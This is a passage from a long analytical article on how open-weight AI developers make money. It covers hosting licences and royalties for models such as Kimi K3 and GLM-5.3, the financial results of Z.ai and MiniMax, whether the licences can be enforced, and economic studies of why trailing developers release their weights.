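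This is a form of open core in which Mistral gives away the model and sells the hosting. The standard version of Large 4 needs eight Nvidia B300 chips, so most companies that want to use it will have to rent it from a hosting provider. By reserving hosting for itself and its licensees, Mistral keeps most of the market that an ordinary open-source licence would have opened to competitors.

### What Z.ai and MiniMax sell

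Most developers of open models don't publish their accounts. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu or Knowledge Atlas) and its Chinese competitor MiniMax have to, because both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The figures below come from each company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Z.ai reports in Chinese yuan (RMB), and its revenue for the first half of 2026 was worth about $142 million.

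| | Z.ai, first half 2025 | Z.ai, first half 2026 | MiniMax, first half 2025 | MiniMax, first half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB 191 million | RMB 954 million | $30.4 million | $116.6 million |
| From API access and related services | 15.2% | 86.5% | 30.3% | 63.4% |
| From private installation | 84.8% | 13.5% | not listed | not listed |
| From its own apps | not listed | not listed | 69.7% | 36.6% |
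| Gross margin | 50.0% | 26.4% | 12.1% | 17.9% |
| Loss | RMB 2.36 billion | RMB 2.07 billion | $402 million | $358 million |

Z.ai used to earn most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines or private clouds. This work brought in 73.7% of its revenue in 2025, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* describes government bodies and telecoms companies, many of them state-owned, as important customers. Z.ai also integrated the model with customers' systems and adapted it to their needs, so they were paying for more than the weights.

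Private installation had a higher margin than Z.ai's cloud services in 2025, at 48.8% against 18.9%, but it takes a lot of labour. Its margin fell from 66.0% in 2024, which Z.ai attributed to the extra resources it needed to deliver what customers wanted. The 2026 accounts imply a further drop, to about 38%. Z.ai deliberately cut back this work as demand grew for its coding models, which customers use through its API or a monthly subscription.

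MiniMax has always relied more on individual consumers, through apps such as Talkie (for chatting with AI characters) and Hailuo AI (for making videos). Its 2025 revenue was $79 million, more than 70% of it from outside China, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). API access and business services overtook the apps in revenue in the first half of 2026. Some of MiniMax's revenue came from closed models, including the Hailuo-02 video model, and its accounts don't separate this from revenue from its open models. It released the weights of a newer video model, H3, shortly after June.

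Both companies have therefore moved towards OpenAI and Anthropic's business of running their own models and charging for access, though customers can also get some of their models elsewhere. Z.ai told investors that "open-source and safety are not cost items", because wide distribution lets its models get feedback from real tasks. Jamison and Yu thought similar learning explained much of the benefit of openness. But Z.ai sees little of what happens when people run its models on someone else's machines, so the feedback must come mostly from its own service or from what users choose to report.

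### Competition from other hosts

Hosting providers have no training costs to recover, so they should be able to charge less than the developer of an open flagship model and take its customers.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which all run cloud businesses, had integrated Z.ai's GLM-5 model within 24 hours of its release, according to Knowledge Atlas, but Z.ai's sales have so far kept growing. Its average API price roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and late August, while use of its platform rose more than fortyfold. On August 16, DeepSeek also raised its prices for replies, by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6. Mozilla calls this the first rise in list prices for an open model, but Z.ai had already raised its API prices by 83% by March.

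A shortage of computing power probably helped make these price rises possible. Z.ai reported that demand had exceeded supply since February 2026, and a host already running at full capacity gains little by undercutting competitors. The price rises therefore don't show what would happen if hosts had plenty of spare capacity. Competition already showed signs of getting tougher by the time Z.ai published its half-year results. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices, although on their own models rather than Z.ai's.

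The developer has some advantages over other hosts. It can sell access before it publishes the weights, and it knows the model well enough to make it run cheaply. Z.ai reports that it cut its computing cost per token by 80% during 2026, using a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips and software that it wrote for them. A competitor that downloads the weights doesn't get that cluster. Many customers also prefer not to run models themselves, which helps both the developer and competing hosts. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high infrastructure costs as a problem with open models and 23% named the difficulty of deployment.

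Low margins are a more serious problem than lost sales. Z.ai's gross margin on its API business was 24.6% in the first half of 2026, and its gross profit across all its businesses covered 12% of its research and development spending. MiniMax's gross profit covered 7%. For now, investors are paying for most of the research at both companies. At the same margins and research budgets, Z.ai would need about eight and a half times as much revenue to cover its research, and MiniMax about fourteen times.

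Competition from other hosts can't explain all of this. Both companies are growing quickly, buying scarce computing power and pricing their services to attract users, and closed developers have lost a lot of money doing the same. To measure the effect of openness, we would need to know what Z.ai could have charged for GLM-5 if it had been the only seller. It might not have been able to charge much more, because customers could have switched to another open model.

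Mistral faces the same limit even though its licence keeps unlicensed hosts from selling Large 4. Around the time it released the weights, it cut its API price roughly in half, from $1.36 to $0.70 per million input tokens and from $4.18 to $2.10 per million output tokens. Mistral says efficiency improvements lowered the model's running costs, but it also had to compete with cheaper open models. On a composite benchmark that KIberblick cites, Large 4 scored 26 at an average of $2.06 per task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, scored 32 at $0.60.

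## Free for most users, paid for large ones: dual licensing

In dual licensing, a developer offers the same product free to some users and on paid terms to others. Mistral's licence for Large 4 is an example, since it lets most companies use the model for free but requires hosts to pay. This lets a developer publish its best model and still charge some of the businesses that use it.

The database program MySQL is the best-known early example. Its Swedish developer, MySQL AB, gave it away under the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL lets anyone use and change a program, but people who distribute a changed version, or a larger program built from it, have to share their source code on the same terms. Websites could run MySQL on their own servers without having to share any code. MySQL AB sold a second licence, without the sharing obligation, to companies that wanted to build MySQL into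 software they sold and keep that software's code secret. Sun Microsystems bought MySQL AB for about $1 billion in 2008.

Users paid MySQL AB if they wanted an exemption from the sharing obligation, regardless of their size or revenue. The company could sell that exemption only because it owned the copyright in the code, so it needed outside programmers to sign over rights to their contributions. A model developer has usually trained its weights alone, so it doesn't need to obtain rights from outside contributors.

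### Why sharing obligations fail in the cloud

The GPL requires people to share their code only if they distribute the program. A cloud company that runs MySQL on its own machines and sells access to it isn't distributing it, so the company doesn't have to share its code or buy the commercial licence.

The AGPL, a stricter version of the GPL, also covers companies that change a program and let customers use it over a network. The database company MongoDB used the AGPL at first, but a cloud company could comply by running the program unchanged or by publishing a few small changes. In October 2018 MongoDB switched to its own licence, which required anyone selling its program as a service to publish the code of everything that ran the service, including monitoring and backup tools. Large cloud companies were unlikely to do that, so they would have to negotiate with MongoDB or not sell the service.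 In 2021 Elastic, which makes the search program Elasticsearch, replaced the permissive Apache 2.0 licence with terms similar to MongoDB's.

Amazon built alternatives instead of using the software under its new licenses. In January 2019 it launched a database that works with applications written for MongoDB, and in 2021 it built a competing search program, OpenSearch, from the last Apache-licensed version of Elasticsearch. Elastic restored an open-source option in 2024.

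Model developers now face the same problem with hosting providers. In *为什么说开放权重是AI创新的引擎？*, a Chinese article on the economics of open weights, 李 (2026) likens the new hosting clauses in AI licences to MongoDB's and Elastic's licence changes. But a host can avoid a model's licence more easily than Amazon avoided Elastic's, because it can offer a different open model instead of having to maintain a whole search program, as Amazon did.

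A sharing obligation would bring in even less money for models than it did for databases, because most hosts run the weights unmodified and have no changes to share. AI developers have therefore given up on sharing obligations and instead specify in the licence which customers must pay.

### Charging by size or by use

Developers set very different limits on free use. The table compares six licences that reserve some uses with two standard open-source licences that reserve none. The Llama, Kimi and MiniMax rows follow the texts of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* and MiniMax's licence for M3. The GLM-5.3 row takes one clause as quoted in Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026) and the remaining terms as described in noze's *GLM-5.3*.

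*Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports the terms for Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) confirms that there are "limited commercial terms" and that many developers can use the model for free, but it doesn't give the threshold.

| Model | Who needs separate permission | Who can use it commercially without asking | Other conditions |
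|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the version | Everyone else | Attribution, and a list of banned uses |
| Mistral Large 2, under Mistral's research licence | Anyone with a commercial purpose | Nobody | The limit also covers the model's output |
| Kimi K3 | Hosting businesses in groups with revenue above $20 million in any 12 months | Everyone else | Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3" |
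| MiniMax M3 | Businesses whose products using the model earn more than $20 million a year | Smaller businesses, after notifying MiniMax once | A "Built with MiniMax M3" label, and no military use |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosting businesses in groups with revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months, which must pass a security review by Z.ai | Everyone else | Copyright notice |
| Muse Spark Open | Hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million in 12 months | Everyone else | A "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and no military or critical infrastructure use |
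| DeepSeek V4, under the MIT licence | Nobody | Everyone | Copyright notice |
| Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Everyone | Notices, including of changed files |

Meta's 700 million user threshold affects only a handful of companies, such as Google and Apple. It is based on how many users a company has when a Llama version is released, so a company that had 600 million users when Llama 3.2 came out can grow past the threshold and keep using that version without permission. The clause keeps Meta's largest competitors from using its work for free, but it can't have been meant to raise much money. A court filing that became public in March 2025 showed that Meta also received a share of revenue from companies that hosted Llama, although most of them were far below the threshold.

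Mistral's research licence, which it used for Mistral Large 2 in 2024, is at the other extreme and the closest to MySQL's approach. Researchers and hobbyists use the model for free, but every business has to pay, even for internal use. This covers the most potential customers, but the developer can't attract them by offering free commercial use. Mistral's terms for Large 4 now focus on hosts.

Moonshot's licence for K3 also focuses on hosts. It defines "Model as a Service" as giving others access to the model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes products that use the model only within specific features, and it excludes passing requests to someone else's copy. A software company with $2 billion in revenue can therefore build K3 into its accounting program without an agreement, while a host with $25 million needs one.

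The $20 million threshold applies to the whole corporate group's revenue from any source, so a small hosting business owned by a large telecoms company exceeds it from the start. A group with a hosting business and revenue above the threshold also needs an agreement before using K3 for "any commercial purpose", such as a cloud company adding K3 to its shopping app. Internal use is exempt, as is any use through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners". The exemption gives those partners a selling point, because their customers don't have to worry about the threshold or about displaying K3's name.

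MiniMax's license requirements depend on how much the customer's product earns, not on whether the customer is a hosting provider. A $2 billion software company that used the model in an accounting program would need MiniMax's written permission if the program brought in more than $20 million a year. The terms are harder to apply to internal use. The definition of commercial use includes supporting a company's commercial "operations", but a model that sorts a bank's internal documents has no obvious product revenue to measure.

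For GLM-5.3, Z.ai uses almost the same licence wording as Moonshot but sets the threshold 500 times higher and requires a security review instead of a commercial agreement. The model is much better than its predecessor at exploiting software flaws, which may explain the review. The licence doesn't mention payment, but it gives Z.ai a say over whether the largest clouds can sell the model, because Z.ai decides what the review involves as long as it acts reasonably. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which were quick to offer GLM-5, all have revenue well above $10 billion and would now have to wait for Z.ai before offering GLM-5.3.

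### Which models get the restrictive licences

Several developers have tightened their licences from one version to the next. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large products display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The K3 licence added the requirement that hosts sign an agreement. Z.ai used the MIT licence up to GLM-5.2.

MiniMax restricted commercial use further, then partly relaxed its terms. It first listed its M2 model under the MIT licence, then changed the listing to a modified version of that licence (MiniMax, *Update LICENSE (#39)*). Anyone who had already downloaded M2 under MIT has a good argument for staying on those terms. For M2.7, MiniMax required written permission for all commercial use, according to ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* (2026). M3's $20 million threshold is less strict. MiniMax may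 have found that the M2.7 terms drove away too many users, but it hasn't published a reason for the change.

In September 2026, Brand and Lambert saw a national pattern in licensing. Google and Meta had switched to Apache 2.0, while the leading Chinese developers were adding restrictions. The pattern didn't last, and by December Meta, Mistral and Amazon had all released large models with special terms for hosts.

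A model's strength now seems to affect its licence terms more than the developer's country does. Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, 2026) but used its own licence for the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open. Alibaba did the same with the small and large versions of Qwen 3.8-Max. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under MIT and kept the security review for the full model. The comparison of G − C with E would suggest this pattern, since a developer has most to gain from reserving the valuable uses of its strongest model.

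DeepSeek V4, a flagship model, is the main exception. 李 lists it under the MIT licence and gives the motive as attracting developers and building the brand.

Restrictions may also discourage people who would never have to pay. GLM-5.3-Flash had 441,348 downloads by September 2, nearly five times as many as the full GLM-5.3, according to noze. Most of that difference is probably because far more people have hardware that can run the smaller model. But even a company far below the threshold has to read a custom licence and ask a lawyer about it, whereas it already knows what MIT and Apache allow.

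### How much a royalty can bring in

A developer can charge hosts a royalty, meaning a percentage of what they earn from the model. Its income is then

**R = r × b × H**

where H is what all hosts together earn by selling access to the model, b the share of those sales made by hosts above the threshold and r the royalty rate.

In an invented example, hosts sell $300 million of access to a model each year, and those above the license's threshold make 70% of the sales, or $210 million. A 20% royalty on those sales earns the developer $42 million. It collects nothing on the other $90 million. Charging the small hosts the same royalty would bring in at most another $18 million, but the developer would have to find and negotiate with each one, and some would drop the model.

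If firms making a quarter of the large hosts' sales drop the model rather than pay, and their customers switch to other models, royalties fall to $31.5 million.

| | Hosts' total sales | Sales subject to royalty | Royalty income |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT licence | $300 million | none | none |
| 20% royalty, every host stays | $300 million | $210 million | $42 million |
| 20% royalty, a quarter of large hosts' sales disappear | $247.5 million | $157.5 million | $31.5 million |

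The developer still earns $31.5 million more than it would under the MIT license, but use of the model drops by about a sixth. The hosts' customers would have spent another $52.5 million on the model, so the royalty pays off unless each of those dollars would have brought the developer more than 60 cents in some other way.

For a company like Moonshot, which mainly sells access to its own models, 60 cents is implausibly high, but it is more realistic for a chip seller. Nvidia makes about 75 cents of gross profit on each dollar of revenue, and hosts spend much of their own revenue on chips, so a royalty that drove hosts away could cost Nvidia more than it brought in. According to RedMonk, Nvidia has put 19 of its models under OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models.

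The loss also depends on where the customers go. If they move to other large hosts that pay the royalty, the developer still collects $42 million. If they move to the developer's own service and it earns a 25% margin there, about what Z.ai earns on its API, it makes $13.1 million on them, more than the $10.5 million it loses in royalties. The developer loses most when customers stay with the same cloud company and pick another model, which large businesses often do because they already have a contract and keep their data there.

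A royalty also affects prices. A host that owes 20% of its revenue has to charge $10 to keep $8 from each sale, so a host below the threshold can undercut it by charging $8. If the royalty applied to all sales as soon as a host passed $20 million in annual revenue, the host would owe $4 million a year, though actual contracts may well phase the payments in. Splitting the business into smaller companies wouldn't avoid the royalty under Moonshot's licence, which adds their revenue together.

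A fixed fee avoids part of this problem because it doesn't make each extra sale more expensive. MiniMax sells some licences this way through Comfy, which makes software for generating images and video. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing*, which covers MiniMax's music model among others, describes a fixed monthly fee for smaller customers and custom annual prices for larger ones. Neither option has a public price list.

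Whatever the form of payment, the developer can't charge more than its model's advantage over the best free alternative is worth. Hosts will pay something for a model that customers specifically request, but even a small fee could be too much if customers would be equally happy with DeepSeek V4, which hosts can offer without paying royalties.

### Hosting prices after the release of Kimi K3

Moonshot offered K3 only on its own platform from July 16, 2026 until it published the weights on July 27. That day, Willison found seven providers selling it on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

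The new licence clearly hadn't deterred the specialist hosts. The analysis site Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Most of the seven therefore probably needed an agreement with Moonshot. More hosts followed, and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 later counted more than ten, including Together AI, Fireworks and DigitalOcean, in *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*.

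A month after the release, Moonshot was still negotiating with the largest clouds, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, over terms for hosting K3. It wanted up to 30% of their revenue from the model, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which cites Reuters. The 30% is Moonshot's opening position with large customers and is not in the licence. In the example above, a 30% royalty would bring in $63 million if every host stayed. The talks were at an early stage. The companies had yet to agree on which revenue to share, what usage data Moonshot would receive and how to audit the number of tokens sold, as 华尔街见闻 reported.

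The matching prices are surprising. Hosts differ in what they pay for chips and how efficiently they run a model, so competition should have pushed their prices for K3 below Moonshot's, as it has with earlier open models.

A royalty could explain this. If a host pays Moonshot 30% of its revenue, it keeps $10.50 of each $15 and has less room to cut prices. Moonshot's agreements could also set a minimum price, though 华尔街见闻 found no evidence that they do. A few hosts, including DigitalOcean, charged slightly less than the rest, so a single minimum at Moonshot's own price can't have applied to every host.

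There are simpler explanations for the matching prices. Seven hosts had just added an enormous model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and copying the developer's price is an easy way to start before anyone knows the running costs. Computing power was also short, and Moonshot paused new sign-ups after K3's launch because it couldn't keep up with demand. The same shortage had probably helped Z.ai start raising its prices while its models were still under the MIT license.

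We also can't tell from the prices who gets the money, because a customer pays $15 whether the host keeps all of it or sends $4.50 to Moonshot. The best test of the licence's effect would be to compare K3's prices with those of a similarly large MIT-licensed model in the same weeks. If hosts had undercut that model's developer but not Moonshot, the licence would be a likely cause of the difference.

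There is more direct evidence that Moonshot collects royalties. 华尔街见闻 reports that Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, and Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, has announced that it will share revenue from Kimi tokens with Moonshot. Neither source gives an amount.

### Can developers enforce these licences?

MySQL AB's paid licence was worth buying because the company owned the copyright in MySQL's code, so anyone who ignored the GPL would have been infringing that copyright. RedMonk points out that courts haven't settled whether copyright covers model weights. If it doesn't, licences that depend on copyright lose their usual legal basis.

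Copyright may not protect weights because of how developers make them. In the United States, it protects original work by a human author. People write the training code and choose the data, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights, and nobody chooses any particular one. A developer could argue that its choices shaped the weights much as a photographer's choices shape a picture, although a photographer can usually foresee the picture. The EU separately protects databases made with substantial investment, but weights may not count as a database.

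Without copyright, a developer can still rely on contract law. Someone who clicks to accept a licence before downloading has probably made a contract, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. If one of them posts the weights on another website, a host that downloads them there can argue that it never accepted the licence. The developer could sue whoever posted the copy, but that wouldn't bring in royalties from the host. Trade secret law doesn't help either, because the developer published the weights itself.

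Moonshot defines the licensed "Software" to include configuration files and code as well as weights. Copyright in code is much more certain than copyright in weights, so a host that copied all of the Software would be at greater risk. A host could avoid that added risk by running the weights with independent software.

Vague terms cause trouble even if the licence is valid. Brand and Lambert note that Z.ai doesn't define "affiliates" in GLM-5.3's licence. The Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law does define, so whose revenue counts towards the $10 billion could differ between the two versions. Moonshot's licence has the same undefined test of "meaningful control" as Mistral's.

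The companies that owe royalties are easy to find. A host has to advertise which models it offers, and a large public company is unlikely to risk a lawsuit over one model when it could pay or choose another. It is harder to check how much a host has sold, or to recognise a model that someone has altered and renamed.

Hosts also have a commercial reason to cooperate, which may matter more than the law. Together AI's partnership with Moonshot covers future open-weight models as well as K3. Modal worked with Moonshot to have K3 running on release day, and DigitalOcean checked its version against Moonshot's benchmarks, according to 华尔街见闻. A host that refused to pay could probably keep running K3, but it might get the next model late and without help. This pressure works only while the developer keeps releasing models that hosts want.

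A private agreement can also include conditions that the public licence lacks. Databricks forbids its business customers to use the Kimi models it offers, or their output, to build a competing model. K3's public licence has no such rule, so anyone who downloads the weights directly is free to do this. Moonshot may have asked for the restriction, though Databricks doesn't say in its terms where it came from.

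Requiring a contract creates a new risk for Chinese developers. In July 2026 US officials raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading an open model as an exchange of information, which the government has less power to block. Interconnected points out that this defence is much weaker for a host that has signed an agreement with Moonshot and pays it regularly. If the US put Moonshot on a sanctions list, paying the royalty would clearly be doing business with it. American hosts could then lose access to K3 but keep selling DeepSeek V4, which requires no agreement with its developer. Charging for a model can also affect whether its developer qualifies for the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act.

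## Why developers behind the leaders release more

Moonshot and Z.ai earn most of their money the way OpenAI and Anthropic do, by running their own models and charging for access, and DeepSeek sells access too. Yet these Chinese developers publish the weights of their strongest models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private, so what a company sells can't be the whole explanation. Some economists put more weight on how far a developer is behind the leaders and what it hopes to gain later.

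A developer that is behind gives up less profit by releasing its weights. Suppose a business saves $10 on a task by using the best closed model, $7 by using a weaker closed model and $6 by using the best free one, and each model costs $1 to run. The free model leaves the business $5 better off. The leading developer can therefore charge up to $5, a margin of $4, while the weaker one can charge only $2, a margin of $1. The weaker developer may not earn even that, because if the leader charges slightly less than $4, the weaker developer would have to sell below cost to win the customer.

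The weaker developer's profit from exclusive access, E, is therefore small, and modest gains elsewhere can be enough to make release worthwhile.

### Habibi's evidence on distance

In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi tested this on 86 language models from a Stanford University dataset. Habibi compared each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge marked out of 100, with the score of the best open model at the time. A model that was 10 points ahead was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to have open weights.

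The score made no measurable difference once Habibi accounted for the lead. If developers mainly withheld weights because capable models are dangerous, the score should have mattered more. But a developer that worries about misuse might also become more willing to release weights once a similar model is free, since its own release would add little danger. The result favours the commercial explanation but doesn't rule out concern about misuse.

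The type of developer also mattered. At the same lead, companies were 18 percentage points less likely than other organisations to release a model, except for Google, Meta and Microsoft, which released about as readily as non-commercial developers. The difference between those three and other companies was as large as the effect of a 20-point lead, so a company's other business still helps explain its releases after accounting for its lead.

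Habibi finished the paper in January 2025, before most of the large Chinese releases, and had to estimate some of the scores. The theory predicts that small companies with few applications of their own will keep their models closed, because they gain little from outside improvements and need the revenue. The Chinese releases fit this prediction badly, since DeepSeek and Moonshot are small next to Google and have few applications, but release their best models.

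### Jamison and Yu's estimate of the later gains

Such companies may accept less revenue now because they hope for future gains. Jamison and Yu tried to measure how much those hopes matter, using a two-stage economic model. Each AI developer first chooses how open to make its AI model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and outside developers then choose which one to build on. The more outside developers an AI model attracts, the better its owner's next one becomes, which attracts more of them in the next round.

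They describe a model's appeal to outside developers as

**appeal = A·q + β·O + γ·q·O + α·p + other factors**

where q is the model's quality, O its openness and p the price of using it. The term that contains both q and O allows openness to matter more for some models than for others.

Jamison and Yu's data cover 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They measured adoption by counting how many developers on Hugging Face built on each model each month, and measured quality with a benchmark index. They scored openness themselves on six criteria, including the licence, disclosure of the training data and how easily others can fine-tune the model. The scoring required some judgement, and some of their judgements are unconvincing. DeepSeek's V3 scores 0.75, but R1, which DeepSeek built from V3 and which is the same size, scores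 only 0.42.

The estimates suggest that openness helps weaker models most. The effect of openness on appeal is

**6.45 − 14.92 × q**

which is positive for models with a quality below 0.43 and negative for better ones. The median observation has a quality of 0.17 and the highest is 0.575. Replacing a custom licence with Apache 2.0 adds one-twelfth to a model's openness score. By these estimates, that would raise adoption of a median model by about 39%, relative to people who choose none of the models, and lower adoption of the best one by about 16%.

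The negative figure for the best models may partly reflect other differences between large and small models, since a freer licence is unlikely to drive people away from a strong model. Jamison and Yu suggest that openness is less useful to most people when a model is strong, because strong models are too large for them to run. That could explain an effect close to zero, but hardly a negative one.

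A second equation links adoption to the quality of the next model. An extra hundred outside developers are associated with an improvement of 0.05, almost a third of the median quality. This estimate uses only 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically weak. Developers that attract many outsiders may also have had more money and staff for the next model.

To compare present and future gains, Jamison and Yu assume that each owner chose the most profitable level of openness. At that level, a little more openness costs exactly what it brings in:

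**κ·O = φ·X₁ + ν·X₂**

The left side of the equation is the cost of a little more openness. X₁ is the number of outside developers it attracts now, and φ is what each is worth immediately, for instance through the complementary services in Leisten's theory. X₂ is the improvement these developers bring to the next model, and ν is what that improvement is worth. The finding that immediate gains cover less than half of the cost comes from fitting this equation to the data.

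The weak point is the estimate of the cost, κ. To find it, the researchers assumed that φ was 2.5, ignored the future, and chose the κ that best matched the openness scores, which was about 105. They then kept that κ and estimated φ at 0.03, roughly one-eightieth of the value they had assumed. They considered repeating the two steps until the values agreed, but the calculation was unstable.

They also tried other starting values and report that the later gains remained the larger part, but these checks offer limited reassurance. Starting from 5 instead of 2.5 doubles κ and both of the other estimates, so their relative sizes stay the same. By the same arithmetic, starting from 1 should have cut κ to about 42, but κ fell to 0.0016. X₁ and X₂ are also hard to tell apart, because X₂ is little more than X₁ multiplied by the quality of the next model.

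Immediate gains plausibly don't pay for openness, since Z.ai and MiniMax are far from covering their research costs. But the "less than half" estimate depends too much on the assumed φ to serve as a measurement.

Jamison and Yu also estimated the immediate gain for each owner separately. Only Alibaba's was clearly above zero, which fits the complements argument because Alibaba has a cloud business. DeepSeek's gain could be anywhere from slightly negative to well above Alibaba's.

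### What a developer learns from models it doesn't run

Jamison and Yu's explanation requires the developer to learn from outsiders, but any developer that releases weights, like Z.ai, sees little of what happens on other companies' machines. Moonshot has had to negotiate with the large clouds for usage data. A developer that runs the model itself can see the questions, the answers and where users give up, although its contracts may prevent it from training on business customers' data. If usage data were the main benefit, closed developers would learn the most.

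Developers learn from what outsiders publish. Jamison and Yu mention fine-tuning methods, collections of preferred answers, and reports of bugs and safety failures. Their data cover people who build on a model rather than people who chat with it, so they fit this kind of learning better than learning from usage. Competitors can read the same work, but outsiders tested their methods on the original developer's model, so the methods are more likely to suit that developer's next model than a competitor's.

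Habibi found some evidence that releasing a model encourages outside engineering work. Meta released its first LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023. Habibi compared the activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with that of about 4,800 programmers on projects unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity rose by 40–140% relative to its earlier level, depending on the method and period. Habibi excluded Meta's own employees, so Meta didn't pay for this work. However, ChatGPT had come out less than three months before the LLaMA release, and interest in language models was already growing quickly. The study also doesn't show how much of the extra work was useful to Meta.

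A release can also bring in usage data indirectly, by advertising the developer's own service. Someone who hears about DeepSeek because its weights are free may use DeepSeek's app, and the company learns from that person's use, as OpenAI does from use of ChatGPT. The developer gains data overall only if the release brings more people to its own service than it sends to other hosts.

### When openness helps a rival

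*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "data flywheel", in which using a model creates knowledge that encourages further use. Jamison and Yu cite the paper in support of their own mechanism. But in the paper's revised version of November 2026, the company that builds an application on the model gains this knowledge. The company gets better at adapting the model, but the model itself doesn't improve.

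The theory covers two periods. In the first, a developer sets a price and a level of openness, and a customer adapts its model for an application. In the second, a rival offers a similar model at a low price. Openness makes the first model easier to adapt, but it also makes switching easier, because the customer can reuse published tools and configurations with the rival's model. The customer's experience with the first model is a reason to stay. When both developers charge the same in the second period, the customer stays if

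**k × Q ≥ η**

where Q is how much it used the first model, k how much it learned from each unit of use and η how open the first model was.

If learning is weak, the developer can't keep the customer without giving up too much revenue now, so it chooses full openness and a high price and lets the customer go. If learning is somewhat stronger, keeping the customer is worthwhile, and the developer restricts openness to make switching harder. If learning is stronger still, the developer cuts its price to encourage use. The customer then gains so much experience that the developer can be more open again without losing the customer.

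Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which full openness is 1.5. Their formulas imply that openness drops to about 0.3 when the developer first tries to keep the customer, rises to 0.4 as learning strengthens, then jumps to 1.1 when the developer cuts its price.

A developer's hopes for the future are therefore a reason to be more open in Jamison and Yu's theory, because outsiders improve the next model, but can be a reason to be less open in Xu and colleagues' theory, because openness helps a future rival. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the developer can expect to keep its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have many customers they can expect to keep, while a newcomer whose customers will probably move to the next good model loses little by making it easier for them to switch. This extends the theory, which assumes that competing models are about equally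 capable and so doesn't directly address how far a developer is behind the leaders.

Xu and colleagues also find that a law requiring full openness can backfire. A developer that can no longer hope to keep its customer has no reason to charge a low price at the start, and the higher price can discourage use more than the openness encourages it. A subsidy for using models can have a similar effect if the developer responds by raising its price and restricting openness. Merging the developer with its customer removes the price the customer pays, which helps when learning is strong but can hurt when it is weak, because the merged company is tied to one model.

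### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts developing artificial general intelligence ahead of profit. He said in July 2026 that the company would probably keep its most advanced models open and that openness and profit could coexist, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026).

DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026. Its first funding round closed at the end of June and raised about RMB 51 billion ($7.6 billion), as 孔 reported in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (2026). In October it raised another $15 billion, nearly twice its original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

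Investors were therefore willing to bet on DeepSeek's future profits even though it gives away its flagship model. They might have paid even more if the model were closed, so their investment doesn't show that openness attracted them.

DeepSeek's investors include Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the carmaker Geely. 孔 points out that the shareholders include companies in chips, electricity and computing, as well as businesses that can use the models. Some of them will sell more of their own products if good models are cheap. DeepSeek sells few complements to its models, but companies that do sell them are now helping to pay for its research. Liang also put in about RMB 20 billion of his own money, two-fifths of the first round, so his personal aims carry unusual weight.

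Government favor may be another reason for Chinese developers to release weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes President Xi Jinping calling for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A developer that follows this policy can expect some goodwill. China's national AI investment fund also took part in DeepSeek's first funding round, but DeepSeek had been releasing its models long before then, and the fund may simply have wanted a share in one of China's best AI companies.

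Releasing a model also builds a developer's reputation, which can help a small company recruit. Engineers and researchers can inspect the published model and its technical report, and the people who built the model get public credit. *Open Sourcing GPTs* cites earlier research in which software companies released code partly to show their technical skill. None of these studies measures how many people a release helps an AI developer hire.

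Free models can also weaken the leaders by forcing down their prices. DeepSeek could do this just by charging little for its own service, but open weights make the pressure last, because other hosts could still sell the model cheaply if DeepSeek raised its prices or closed. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that commentators have talked of a DeepSeek "death zone", in which more expensive or less capable models can't survive, and have questioned the stock market plans of OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, 孔 nevertheless reported that Anthropic was likely to list in November, at a value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Even if the leaders lost revenue, DeepSeek would share the benefit with every other competitor.

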